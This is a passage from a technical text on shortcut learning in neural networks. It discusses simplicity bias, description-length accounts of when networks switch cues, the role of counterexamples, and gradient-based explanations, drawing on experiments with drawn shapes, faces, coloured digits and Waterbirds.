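Unlike these experiments, the grid experiment of Scimeca and colleagues gave a network a choice between colour and shape, along with two other cues, scale (the size of the shape) and orientation. They coloured the shapes in dSprites, a collection of computer-drawn images of plain shapes on a black background. Each cue took three values, which makes 81 possible combinations. The training set contained only the three combinations on the diagonal of the grid, where all four cues predict the same label. For example, label 1 might always go with a small red square at one particular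 angle. The position of the shape varied at random.

After training, Scimeca and colleagues tested the networks on all 81 combinations of cue values and scored their answers against each cue in turn. Each cue has three values, so a network that uses only colour scores 33.3 per cent against any other cue.

They trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer convolutional network called ResNet20, and a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate to one another. They trained each one ten times with different initial weights. Colour dominated in all three types, with scores near 100 per cent. The fully connected network and the transformer ignored the other cues, while ResNet20 made some use of scale, less of shape and least of orientation. When the experimenters stopped colour from predicting the label, scale became the dominant cue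 and the order of the rest stayed the same.

To test whether this order follows simplicity, they measured each cue's complexity. They trained versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of channels, and defined a cue's complexity as the number of parameters in the smallest version that could label the training images by that cue with less than 1 per cent error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even the largest version, with 273,000 parameters, could not learn the orientation labels to this standard.

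They also looked at how much of the space of possible weights leads to each cue. For instance, they trained a network to rely on orientation by using all combinations with orientation as the label. They then shifted its weights by a random amount, retrained it on the diagonal set for 50 epochs (passes through the training data), and checked which cue it used. The larger the shift after which a network still returns to its cue, the wider that cue's basin of attraction. Networks that relied on colour returned to it even after large shifts, while networks that relied on other cues switched to colour more often as the shifts grew. The results for ResNet20 were as follows.

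| Cue | Order of preference | Smallest network that learned the cue | Order by width of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1,200 parameters | 1 |
| Scale | 2 | 4,600 parameters | 3 |
| Shape | 3 | 17,600 parameters | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | more than 273,000 parameters | 4 |

The order of preference matches the order of complexity exactly, but ranking the cues by basin width swaps scale and shape. This mismatch is a small problem for the proposed explanation that networks prefer simple cues because those cues occupy more of the weight space. However, basin width measures that space only indirectly, because it depends on what gradient descent does after each shift as well as on how many weight settings correspond to the cue.

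Another experiment supports the explanation more loosely. Scimeca and colleagues found curved paths through weight space between solutions, along which the network kept fitting the diagonal set almost perfectly. On the path from a colour solution to an orientation solution, the network relied on colour until near the end.

These results match what a simplicity prior predicts when cues are equally predictive. Every type of network relied on the simplest cue, even when the initial weights changed. D'Amour and colleagues had found that the random seed could determine which shortcut a network learned. Perhaps the seed matters less here because the cues differ so much in complexity, by a factor of nearly four between colour and scale alone.

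However, four cues have only 24 possible orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance about once in 24 times. The experimenters measured complexity in parameters rather than bits, so the match supports the predicted order but does not test the exponential form of the bound. They also measured it with the same kind of network whose choices it is meant to explain. Because the cues predicted the label equally well, the experiment cannot show how much accuracy a network will give up for a simpler rule. Shah and colleagues examined that question with collages of digits and photographs.

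Scimeca and colleagues gave the four cues equal status, so there was no intended rule and a network that relied on colour was neither right nor wrong. The results therefore don't show that the prior is a good one either.

### Ethnicity, gender and age

The same group also experimented with photographs of faces, where the choice of cue has clearer consequences. They used UTKFace, which contains more than 33,000 pictures labelled with age, gender and ethnicity, and divided each cue into two classes. In the training set, all three cues again predicted the label equally well. All three types of network relied most on ethnicity, then on gender, and least on age. When ethnicity was left out, they relied most on gender. Scimeca and colleagues connect these results with the dominance of colour among the drawn shapes, and suggest that the networks were using skin colour.

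A network meant to estimate age might judge people by their ethnicity instead if most of the older people in its training data share one ethnicity. Scimeca and colleagues conclude that people have to intervene in training to prevent this. Even if the rule based on ethnicity is shorter, its shortness is no reason for the network's designer to accept it.

The face experiment is weaker evidence about simplicity than the experiment with drawn shapes. The preference was less extreme, and the fully connected network varied more from run to run. Scimeca and colleagues did not measure the complexity of the three cues, so nobody knows whether ethnicity was the simplest. None of the three cues could fully explain the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal set, which suggests that the networks also used an unlabeled cue. The order of the basins matched the order of preference, but the loss rose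 most steeply around the solutions that used gender, the second most preferred cue. Scimeca and colleagues had expected the steepest rise around the least preferred cue.

### Simple, or just easy to extract

Colour and orientation differ in how easily they can be detected, as well as in the length of their rules. A single pixel inside a shape reveals its colour, but detecting its orientation takes several pixels that lie far apart. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues call this kind of ease availability and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably a cue indicates the label in training. The grid experiment gave all four cues the same predictivity but did not control their availability. An explanation based on availability therefore also predicts that the network will pick colour.

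*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) tested a network that could use either a low-level visual cue or a more abstract one made of symbols. The network favoured the low-level cue when both were equally present. When networks were trained on one cue at a time, the symbols took by far the most epochs to learn. The proposed explanation is that both rules would reduce the training error equally well, and the network learns the one it can reach in fewer steps.

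A network can pick a cue that is easier to learn over one that predicts the label slightly better. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) describes networks trained on images with four shapes and four textures. Shape always determined the label, and texture nearly always matched it. When texture and shape conflicted at test time, a small convolutional network followed texture on 87.9 per cent of the images and a small vision transformer on 93.7 per cent. When training began with random textures instead, the convolutional network followed texture on only 10.2 per cent of the conflicting images. But the random textures supplied counterexamples, so the two cues no longer predicted the label almost equally well.

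Simplicity, availability and speed of learning are hard to separate because they usually go together. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) lists many definitions of a simple feature that researchers have used, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, how slowly the output changes with the input, the number of parameters a model needs, and Kolmogorov complexity. There is no consensus on which is right, but Paren expects them to agree in most cases that aren't specially constructed.

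Paren's own experiments use such a constructed case, called parity. The input is a string of binary digits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among a hidden half of the digits is odd or even. This rule is short, since for strings of 18 digits it takes less than 16 bits to specify which nine matter, plus a small fixed program to count the ones. It is also hard to learn, because no single digit helps predict the label.

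A preference for short rules helped with strings of 16 digits. A transformer and a simpler fully connected network both learned the parity rule reliably from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings, although they could have memorised the examples instead. But on strings of 18 digits, a transformer with 80,000 training examples labelled only 50.6 per cent of strings correctly after 10,000 training steps, hardly better than guessing. With 100,000 steps, it learned the rule perfectly. The rule was equally short in both runs, so its length alone cannot explain why the network failed to learn it in 10,000 steps.

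To separate simplicity from ease of learning, an experiment would therefore have to pair a short rule that is hard to learn, such as parity, with a longer, easily learned rule that predicts the label equally well. The two explanations would then predict different choices, whereas in the grid experiment both predict that the network picks colour.

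## How the amount of data and the number of counterexamples change the choice

As long as colour and shape both predict every label, adding more pictures doesn't change the odds between them. Most real shortcuts, however, sometimes fail. Some cows in the training photographs stand on sand or snow, so the rule "grass means cow" makes errors, and it makes more of them as the collection grows. A learner that weighs a rule's length against its accuracy should therefore use a short, rough rule when it has few examples and a longer, more accurate one when it has many. A short calculation shows when it should switch.

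### Paying for a rule and for its errors

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) sets out the calculation with two people, Alice and Bob. Both have the same pictures, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can use a two-part code, sending a rule and then corrections for the pictures it mislabels. According to the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, the best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

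If a rule gives the correct label a probability p, an efficient code spends −log2 p bits on that label. A rule that is right 90 per cent of the time, and gives its answers a probability of 0.9, costs 0.152 bits for each label it gets right and 3.32 bits for each one it gets wrong. The average is 0.469 bits per label. A rule that is right 99 per cent of the time costs 0.081 bits per label, and one that is always right costs nothing once Bob has it. If the rule takes L bits and costs an average of h bits per label, the message for N labels takes

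total length = L + N × h.

The rule with the shortest total description also has the highest posterior probability under a prior that weights rules by length, because encoding N labels at h bits each corresponds to a likelihood of 2^(−Nh).

Two rules tie when their totals are equal, which happens at

N = (L_intended − L_shortcut) / (h_shortcut − h_intended).

Suppose the shortcut takes 100 bits to send and is right 90 per cent of the time, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and is right 99 per cent of the time. The intended rule is 900 bits longer but saves an average of 0.388 bits per label, so it gives a shorter total after about 2,320 examples. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 569 bits for the shortcut and 1,081 for the intended rule. With 10,000, they are 4,790 and 1,808.

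If the shortcut is right 99 per cent of the time and the intended rule is always right, the saving falls to 0.081 bits per label, and the choice switches to the intended rule at about 11,100 examples. If the shortcut is never wrong in training, as with the circles and squares, the intended rule saves nothing on the labels, and its total description stays 900 bits longer however many such examples the designer adds.

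The same formula gives the number of counterexamples needed to overcome a 900-bit difference when the intended rule is always right:

| Training examples | Counterexamples needed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 316 | 31.6% |
| 10,000 | 114 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 76 | 0.08% |

Alice needs more bits to identify a rare counterexample than a common one, because she has to single it out from more pictures. As the dataset grows, the number of counterexamples needed to change the choice therefore falls slowly, while their share of the dataset falls steeply. A claim that "1 per cent of counterexamples is enough" means little without the size of the dataset.

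### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch cues at the point this arithmetic predicts. Their networks have to decide whether a handwritten digit is at least five, and the intended cue is the digit's shape. Each image belongs to one of two environments. In one, the low digits are green and the high digits are red, and in the other the colours are reversed. If three quarters of the images come from one environment, colour alone correctly predicts three quarters of the labels.

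The last column of pixels can carry a watermark, a black-and-white pattern taken from a fixed set that is specific to each environment. A network that has memorised the patterns can identify an image's environment and then predict the label from the colour. This rule is long because it has to include every pattern, and it fails in any new environment with new patterns.

The experimenters used two main set-ups. The first had no watermarks, and three quarters of the images came from one environment, so the network could learn either a crude colour rule or a longer digit rule that was always right. The second had watermarks, and its two environments were equally common, so colour alone predicted nothing. They also flipped 15 per cent of the labels in this set-up, which limited the digit rule to 85 per cent accuracy. The colours followed the flipped labels, so a network that memorised all 100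 watermark patterns could get every label right.

### Measuring length by speed of learning

Predicting a switch between rules requires knowing the length of each rule in bits. Sending a network's weights takes far too many bits to be a useful measure of that length. Blier and Ollivier calculate that a million weights at 32 bits each take about 200 times as many bits as a plain list of the labels in CIFAR-10.

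Marty and colleagues instead used prequential coding, in which Alice never sends a rule. She and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree on how to train them. Alice sends the first few labels uncompressed, using one bit each when there are two classes. Both then train their networks on those labels and predict the next batch, and Alice sends only the information needed to correct the predictions. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process. At the end Bob has all the labels, and by training on them he gets the same network as Alice. With this method, Blier and Ollivier could encode the 60,000 training labels of MNIST in about 4,100 bits, compared with 199,000 for a plain list.

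The total covers both the labels and the rule. To isolate the rule, Marty and colleagues subtracted the bits that the final network would have needed for the same labels. This leaves the extra bits needed while the network was still learning. In the simplest case, a network guesses until it has seen n examples and is right from then on, and its rule is n bits long. Marty and colleagues write that "simplicity relates to ease of learning", since a rule that takes fewer examples to learn has a shorter length.

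To measure one cue at a time, they shuffled all the others so that only that cue predicted the label, then trained new networks on increasingly large samples. They also counted half-trained networks as candidates, since a rough description of the digits' shapes is shorter and less accurate than a full one.

### Where the networks switched

Marty and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on datasets of many sizes with all the cues in place. They then shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. They counted a network as having switched from colour to digits when shuffling the digits lowered accuracy more than shuffling the colours did.

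Across all the variations tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. They were also close in value, which a high correlation alone would not guarantee. The networks stopped using colour earlier when it was a noisier guide to the label. They switched from the digits to the watermarks earlier when the digits were noisier, and later when there were more patterns to memorise. The main discrepancy was that the networks switched gradually, whereas the ideal learner switches at a single point. Marty and colleagues suggest that near the switch a network uses a mixture of both cues.

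*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), by a second group, reports similar results. Networks trained in the ordinary way on coloured digits reached 69 per cent accuracy after the colours shifted if they had 500 training images, and 90 per cent if they had 2,000. Some of that gain came from recognising digits better, but networks that saw the digits in grey, and so could not rely on colour, improved only from 82 to 93 per cent. The accuracy lost to colour therefore fell from 13 percentage points to 3.

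The experiments with watermarks show that more data can also lead a network away from the robust rule. Suppose the earlier example has a third rule of 5,000 bits that is always right in training but depends on the environment. It is 4,000 bits longer than the intended rule but encodes each label in 0.081 fewer bits. The ideal learner then uses the shortcut below 2,320 examples, the intended rule between 2,320 and about 49,500, and the third rule above that. Marty and colleagues observed both kinds of switch, each in a separate set-up, and point out that limiting the training data can therefore keep a network on the robust rule.

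The preference for short rules kept the network using the digits until there was enough data to overcome it, so that preference did not cause the failures above the upper threshold. The dermatology network that relied on ink marks is a similar case.

Transformers can also abandon a general rule after learning it. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained them on several kinds of task, including predicting draws from urns that each held a different mixture of balls. A network can memorise the training urns or learn to estimate any urn's mixture from the draws so far. The networks memorised when there were few urns and learned the general method when there were many. With an intermediate number, they learned the general method first and later switched to memorising, which made them worse at predicting draws from new urns. A formula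 that weighs each strategy's errors against its complexity predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, although Wurgaft and colleagues had to fit three free parameters.

### Rational by whose measure?

This arithmetic is why Marty and colleagues call it rational for a learner with few examples to choose the most compact account of them, even if that account is a shortcut or a list of memorised answers.

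Given the description lengths of the two rules, choosing the shortcut is correct. In the example with 1,000 pictures, the evidence favors the intended rule by 388 bits, but that rule takes 900 more bits to describe. To choose the intended rule, a learner would need information that is not in the pictures.

But the lengths come from the same network that is being judged. If a poor choice of activation function made a network need ten times as many images to learn the digits, the estimated length of the digit rule would rise about tenfold. The predicted switch from colour to digits would move with it, so a network that relied on colour for ten times as long would still count as rational. The test therefore can't detect this kind of handicap, and the close agreement between prediction and observation may show only that networks learn whichever rule is easier for them to learn.

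Other work confirms that prequential coding measures length relative to a learner. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines the prequential total as the information in a dataset "relative to a learning algorithm". *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that the total gives an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the data only after one adds the length of the learning algorithm. For example, a network with a built-in shape detector would learn shape from a handful of pictures, but the prequential total would leave out the length of the detector, which is part of the learning algorithm. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats the subtraction that isolates the rule as a useful but unrigorous estimate.

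In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give the most exact statement. They prove that, on average, for networks that fit their training data nearly perfectly without memorising it, learning takes at least as many extra bits as describing the trained weights. However, they measure that description in a code that gives short codewords to the weights the training procedure tends to produce, so a rule counts as short if this network, trained this way, often ends up with it.

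Marty and colleagues' result is still informative because they measured each cue alone and predicted what would happen when the cues competed. A network that learned the digits from a thousand grey images might still have ignored them in a million coloured ones. Instead, ease of learning and accuracy traded off at close to the rate set by the two-part code. This is good evidence of an exchange rate between ease and accuracy, but the experiment could not have settled whether ease is the same as brevity.

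### What an independent measure would need

An independent test would have to fix the description language and calculate the rules' lengths before anyone trained a network. It would also have to include rules that, like parity, are short but hard to learn. The predicted order of the switches should stay the same under another reasonable language, or the experimenter could pick the language that fits the results.

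An older experiment comes close to such a case. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always "the sequence contains a 2", but the intended rule varied. In one version it was "contains a 1", and in another "the first number equals the last". They replaced between 0 and 50 per cent of the sequences with counterexamples, which contained a 2 but did not satisfy the intended rule.

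Counterexamples making up 0.1 per cent of the data, or 200 sequences, were enough for the network to learn the intended rule "contains a 1" without error. When the intended rule was "first equals last", the network failed even with a large share of counterexamples.

The two ways of measuring length give opposite verdicts on that failure. In an ordinary programming language, "first equals last" takes one short line, perhaps a few dozen bits more than "contains a 2". Correcting the shortcut's errors on 200 counterexamples would take about 2,280 bits, so a learner that minimised program length would have switched at the lowest rate tested. But Lovering and colleagues also measured the rules by prequential coding, which put "contains a 2" at about 370 bits and "first equals last" at about 398,000. A plain list of all the labels takes only 200,000. By the network's own measure, then, the intended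 rule was never worth its price, and staying with the shortcut was rational. By program length it was a blunder. (Lovering and colleagues put lengths greater than a plain list down to overfitting when the network had seen few examples.)

Paren's parity rule behaves similarly. These cases are evidence against the view that networks minimise program length in a language like Python. Networks could still minimise it in some other language, in which comparing two distant numbers takes many bits.

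*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) measures simplicity without training a network. It compares hand-written grammars by their posterior probability, which is higher for grammars that are shorter and fit the sentences better, and then checks which grammar's rule a transformer learns. For one kind of data, this removes the circularity of judging simplicity by what a network learns, although people still had to choose the grammars and the notation.

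### How few counterexamples are enough

The same paper directly tests the effect of counterexamples in language. To turn "the boy who can swim is happy" into a question, English speakers move the main verb, "is", to the front. A cruder rule would move the first helping verb, "can". The experimenters trained transformers on 100,000 examples that fitted both rules. On new sentences where the rules differ, the networks trained to predict every word applied the English rule about 75 per cent of the time, though this varied widely between random seeds. After the experimenters added 10,000 examples that only the English rule fitted, the networks got such sentences right within a few thousand training steps.

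The experimenters also switched off parts of the networks. In networks trained on the ambiguous examples, they found one part that followed the English rule and another that followed the crude one, and both were still there at the end of training. With the added examples, they could not find a part that followed the crude rule, even after trying 128 settings of the search. In this experiment, 10,000 examples in 110,000 were enough, but the experimenters did not look for the smallest number that would be.

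Lovering and colleagues studied language models already trained on large amounts of text. They looked for the smallest share of counterexamples the models needed to learn a grammatical rule instead of a shortcut, using 20 pairs of a rule and a shortcut with about 2,000 training sentences per pair. The easier the rule was to learn relative to the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the models needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. When the rule was easier than the shortcut, the models learned it without any counterexamples. Lovering and colleagues caution that they have not shown that ease of learning is the cause.

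*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports how common counterexamples must be for agents that learn by trial and error to learn the intended goal. In one task, a simulated mouse was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which lay in the top left corner of most training mazes. If the cheese was elsewhere in too few of the mazes, the mouse learned to go to the corner. To prevent such errors, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent counterexamples in this task and in another with keys and chests, but only about 1 per cent in a third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish. In earlier work with the video game CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough.

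The paper attributes these thresholds to training that tolerates small losses of reward, and does not mention description length. An agent that goes to the corner loses reward only in the unusual mazes. If these make up 1 per cent of the total, its score is within about 1 per cent of the best possible, and a training procedure that tolerates such a loss may stop there. On this account the share of counterexamples matters, whereas in the two-part code their number matters more. Because training keeps generating new mazes, longer training supplies more counterexamples even when their share is fixed, so a learner that minimised total length would eventually switch. In the task with the dish, much longer training made the agents only slightly more robust, which fits the tolerance explanation better.

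A theoretical result fits the two-part code better. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a small network trained on data where the label depends on whether two binary digits differ, but a third digit nearly always matches the label. They prove that when counterexamples are rare enough, the network still follows the third digit after as many examples as it would need to learn the intended rule if there were no shortcut. The two-part code implies a similar delay. If the shortcut is right 99 per cent of the time, switching to the intended rule shortens the code by only 0.081 bits per label, compared with a full bit when there is no shortcut, so learning the rule takes about twelve times as many examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar also have preliminary evidence that when counterexamples make up a constant share of the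 data, the network eventually learns the intended rule but keeps the shortcut alongside it, whereas an ideal two-part learner would drop the shortcut.

Networks that see too few counterexamples to abandon the shortcut often memorise them instead. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) found that image classifiers often got every counterexample in the training set right and still did badly on new ones. The networks relied almost exclusively on the shortcut when it was a very simple cue, such as the brightness of the background. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes the same pattern and uses it to find the counterexamples, because a small change to the image is more likely to change a memorised answer.

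Memorising counterexamples is compatible with both readings of shortcut learning, because a two-part learner also keeps a list of exceptions for a while. Showing that a network has kept its list for too long requires an independent measure of the intended rule's length.

Networks can learn a lot from a few counterexamples when training gives those examples extra weight. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* weighted the fragile examples more heavily, which raised accuracy from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent on the worst-served group of images in Waterbirds, a collection in which the background usually matches the type of bird. On coloured digits, *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) cut the share of counterexamples from 20 to 1 per cent, and accuracy on the worst-served group fell only from 98.4 to 95.1 per cent. The networks could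 therefore still learn the intended rule at 1 per cent. Extra weight acts like extra copies of the counterexamples, so a two-part learner would need fewer of them to switch, but nothing in the pictures themselves justifies counting a blue circle more than a red one.

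## Where gradient training departs from Occam's razor

A learner that weighs a rule's length against its accuracy should never choose a rule when another is both shorter and more accurate. Puli, Zhang and colleagues built a small task in which ordinary training learns the longer, less accurate rule (*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, 2023).

Puli and colleagues trained a model on 1,000 examples, each a list of 300 numbers with a label of +1 or −1. One of the numbers, the stable cue, always equals the label. Another, the shortcut, is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label in 90 per cent of these examples. The other 298 are random draws from a bell curve and carry no information about the label. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the sign of the total. The researchers then tested it on new examples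 in which the shortcut had the same sign as the label only 10 per cent of the time.

After 50,000 passes through the data, the model labelled every training example correctly but got fewer than 40 per cent of the shifted test examples right. On new examples, it was right about 90 per cent of the time when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30 per cent of the time when the shortcut disagreed. At these rates, it would score about 84 per cent on fresh data from the training distribution. A model using only the shortcut would score 90 per cent on that data, and one using only the stable cue would score 100 per cent.

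The stable cue also gives a shorter description of the labels. Picking one number out of 300 takes about 8 bits, and copying its sign takes a small fixed program. Naming the shortcut takes just as many bits, but a two-part code then needs another 469 bits to correct its errors on 1,000 labels. A language with a very short name for the shortcut would save 8 bits at most. The trained model makes no training errors, but only because it also uses the random numbers, and encoding their weights takes 298 bits even at one bit each. The learned rule is therefore both longer and less accurate than the stable cue, an outcome that the correct-application reading rules out.

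### Why small weights favour the shortcut

Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the loss. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, keeps falling as the margins grow and never reaches zero. Gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the weights after the model has fitted every example, and only their proportions converge. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a linear model that can fit its data, the proportions approach those of the max-margin solution, the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

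The stable cue can do this alone with a weight of 1, so its sum of squares is 1. The shortcut is ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 gives a margin of 1 wherever it agrees with the label and adds only 0.01 to the sum of squares. This leaves the counterexamples on the wrong side, but the model can memorise them with the random numbers. Suppose it adds to its weights a small multiple of one counterexample's random numbers, with the sign of the label. That example's margin rises in proportion to a sum of 298 squares. The margin of any other example changes in proportion to a sum of 298 products with mixed signs, which mostly cancel. With enough random numbers, many tiny weights can correct a few counterexamples while hardly affecting the other examples.

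Suppose there are ten counterexamples among the 1,000. By a standard large-sample approximation, the smallest adequate weights have a sum of squares of about 0.24, compared with 1 for the stable cue alone. The shortcut then moves each margin by about 1.25 and the stable cue by only 0.24, and the random numbers make up the difference. A new counterexample would typically have a margin of −1, and the model would misclassify more than 99 per cent of such examples. Every exception lengthens a two-part code, but exceptions add very little to the sum of squares if the model can spread them over many small weights.

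Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the stable cue if the shortcut is large enough and the counterexamples are few enough relative to the number of random coordinates. Their own experiment may not meet the second condition. It had about 100 counterexamples and 298 random coordinates, which are only just enough to memorise the counterexamples without disrupting predictions on the other 900 examples. Memorising them this way takes large weights, and by the same approximation, the smallest adequate solution relies almost entirely on the stable cue. If so, the model failed because of the path gradient descent took over 50,000 passes, not because of the solution it was approaching. The experiment still shows that training can miss a better rule, but the preference for large margins may not fully explain why.

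Puli and colleagues propose rewarding equal margins instead of large ones. In their linear task, requiring the same margin on all 1,000 examples gives 1,000 equations for 300 weights, and only the stable cue satisfies them all. They tried four losses that penalise overly large margins, and all four improved on ordinary training in this task. On Waterbirds, the new losses raised accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy from 70.8 per cent to between 75.9 and 80.5 per cent. On photographs of celebrities sorted by hair colour, where gender is the shortcut, the lowest group accuracy rose from 72.8 per cent to between 79.4 and 82.8 per cent. The data and the lengths of the rules were the same under every loss, so neither can account for the improvement.

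Other work supports the memorisation part of the explanation. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) compares training with and without random features specific to each example. Without these features, the model first learns the shortcut, but its errors on the counterexamples keep the loss up until it switches to the intended cue. When the features are present, the model memorises the counterexamples instead, and the loss no longer drives it to switch. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a small set of neurons does much of this memorising. Disturbing those neurons greatly affected training accuracy on the counterexamples but hardly affected accuracy on the other examples.

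### Loud cues and large objects

In most real tasks no cue is perfect, and the best rule uses several. A fair test must therefore measure how much more a network relies on the shortcut than the evidence justifies. Hermann and colleagues do this by comparing networks with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible given how the data are generated.

Hermann and colleagues generate each example from two hidden numbers, one for the intended cue and one for the shortcut, drawn from bell curves whose centres depend on the label. The sign of the intended cue matches the label 90 per cent of the time, and the shortcut's does so less often. If the shortcut matches 85 per cent of the time, then with the correlation they chose between the cues, the optimal rule weights the intended cue about 2.5 times as heavily as the shortcut and is right 90.7 per cent of the time. A learner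 that ignored the shortcut would be slightly less accurate.

The experimenters then multiply each hidden number by an amplitude and spread it over an input of 100 numbers. Raising a cue's amplitude makes it more available without changing how well it predicts the label, so the optimal rule for the hidden numbers stays the same. They define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it, on a scale from −1 to 1.

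When the two cues predicted equally well, networks relied more on the one with the larger amplitude. If the difference in amplitude was large enough, they did so even when that cue predicted less well. Adding layers increased this bias, for example in a series where the shortcut had 64 times the amplitude of the intended cue and matched the label 85 per cent of the time.

Hermann and colleagues found the same effect in pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape encoded one of the hidden numbers. They enlarged the circle to up to five times its original area, and an 18-layer convolutional network relied more on the circle's colour as the circle grew. At four times the area, the network relied more on the circle's colour than the square's even when the square's was the better predictor.

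Description length cannot explain these preferences. "Go by the circle's colour" is the same rule whether the circle is large or small, and a program can undo a factor of 64 with about six bits. The results match the failure reading's prediction that a cue might win because it fills more pixels, even if its rule is no shorter.

The evidence from photographs is less clear. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Waterbirds images in which the type of bird matched the label 99 per cent of the time, and varied how well the background matched it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Networks relied more on the bird when the experimenters enlarged it or removed patches of the background or its colour. But the optimal classifier is given the type of bird, while these networks had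 to learn to recognise birds from about 1,200 images. If they could recognise birds only roughly, some of their extra reliance on the background was reasonable.

Hermann and colleagues also prove that, in a very wide two-layer linear network, amplitude has no effect on which cue the network relies on. If the network uses ReLU, it is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplitude and the distance of its bell curve's centre from zero. That distance is 1.28 for a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85 per cent of the time. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less reliable cue once that cue's amplitude is about 24 per cent larger. The proof assumes that the data scatter little around their centres and replaces the network's exact formula with a quadratic approximation. It establishes the direction of the bias but not its size, and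 the difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure of sensitivity.

### When a network ignores a better cue

Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 collages, each with a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST in one half and a photograph of a car or truck from CIFAR-10 in the other. Every 0 was paired with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Shuffling the photographs between collages had essentially no effect on the networks' answers, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. One of the networks classified the photographs with 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on them alone.

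This extreme preference for the simpler cue is consistent with Occam's razor. Telling a 0 from a 1 is easier to describe than telling a car from a truck, and the networks did it more accurately. A two-part learner would ignore the photographs too, because the digits already predict every label.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, made a network use the photographs by blocking the cues it had already learned. He trained a small four-layer network on the collages and found the three directions in each layer's input that its weights amplified most. He then retrained from fresh weights, removing those directions from every update, and repeated the process over many rounds. At first, exchanging the 0s and 1s made nearly every answer wrong, while exchanging the cars and trucks changed nothing. In later rounds, exchanging the cars and trucks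 caused errors on more than 70 per cent of collages. The network could therefore have learned to use the photographs from the start. But the later networks made more errors on ordinary held-out collages, so relying on the digits worked better for the training distribution. On larger networks, the method did little better than combining networks from separate random starts.

A second experiment by Shah and colleagues is a better candidate for a departure from Occam's razor. They built inputs of 50 numbers, with one simple cue and 49 complex ones. For the simple cue, a single threshold gives the right label 95 per cent of the time. For each complex cue, the two labels alternate over seven bands, so a rule needs six thresholds, but that rule is always right. Networks trained on these data scored about 94 to 95 per cent on the test. Shuffling all 49 complex cues made almost no difference, but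 shuffling the simple one reduced accuracy to 50 per cent. When the simple cue was removed, the same networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and made no errors.

Whether this was a mistake depends on how we measure the length of the complex rule. The simple cue makes errors only in a narrow band around its threshold, which contains a tenth of the examples and where both labels are equally likely. A good code uses one bit to correct each of those examples and none for the rest, or 0.1 bits per label on average. If a threshold takes ten bits, the complex rule's five extra thresholds take 50, so it gives a shorter total code after about 500 examples. The answer may be different if we measure length by how many examples the network needs to learn a rule, as Marty and colleagues do. A complex rule that takes 5,000 examples to learn would then be worth learning only with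 about 50,000. Shah and colleagues checked that they had enough data to learn the complex cues, but not that they had ten times that amount. As with the rule "first equals last", ignoring the better cue was a mistake if we measure program length, but not necessarily if we measure the number of examples the network needs.

Their networks also memorised training examples, reaching between 98.4 and 99.9 per cent training accuracy although the simple cue correctly predicts only about 95 per cent of the labels. Like the model of Puli and colleagues, the networks combined an imperfect cue with corrections that worked only on the training examples.

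Shah and colleagues define simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary. Puli and colleagues point out that this definition cannot explain the result in their own paper, because the shortcut and the stable cue each need only one straight boundary. They add that a tendency to learn simple functions first does not explain why a network fails to learn the better cue later.

### Gradient starvation

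One proposed reason is gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Under cross-entropy loss, an example's effect on the weights shrinks as its margin grows. At a margin of 5, the effect is just over 1% of what it is at a margin of 0. Once a network has used colour to give most pictures a large margin, they contribute almost nothing to further learning, even though they also contain information about shape.

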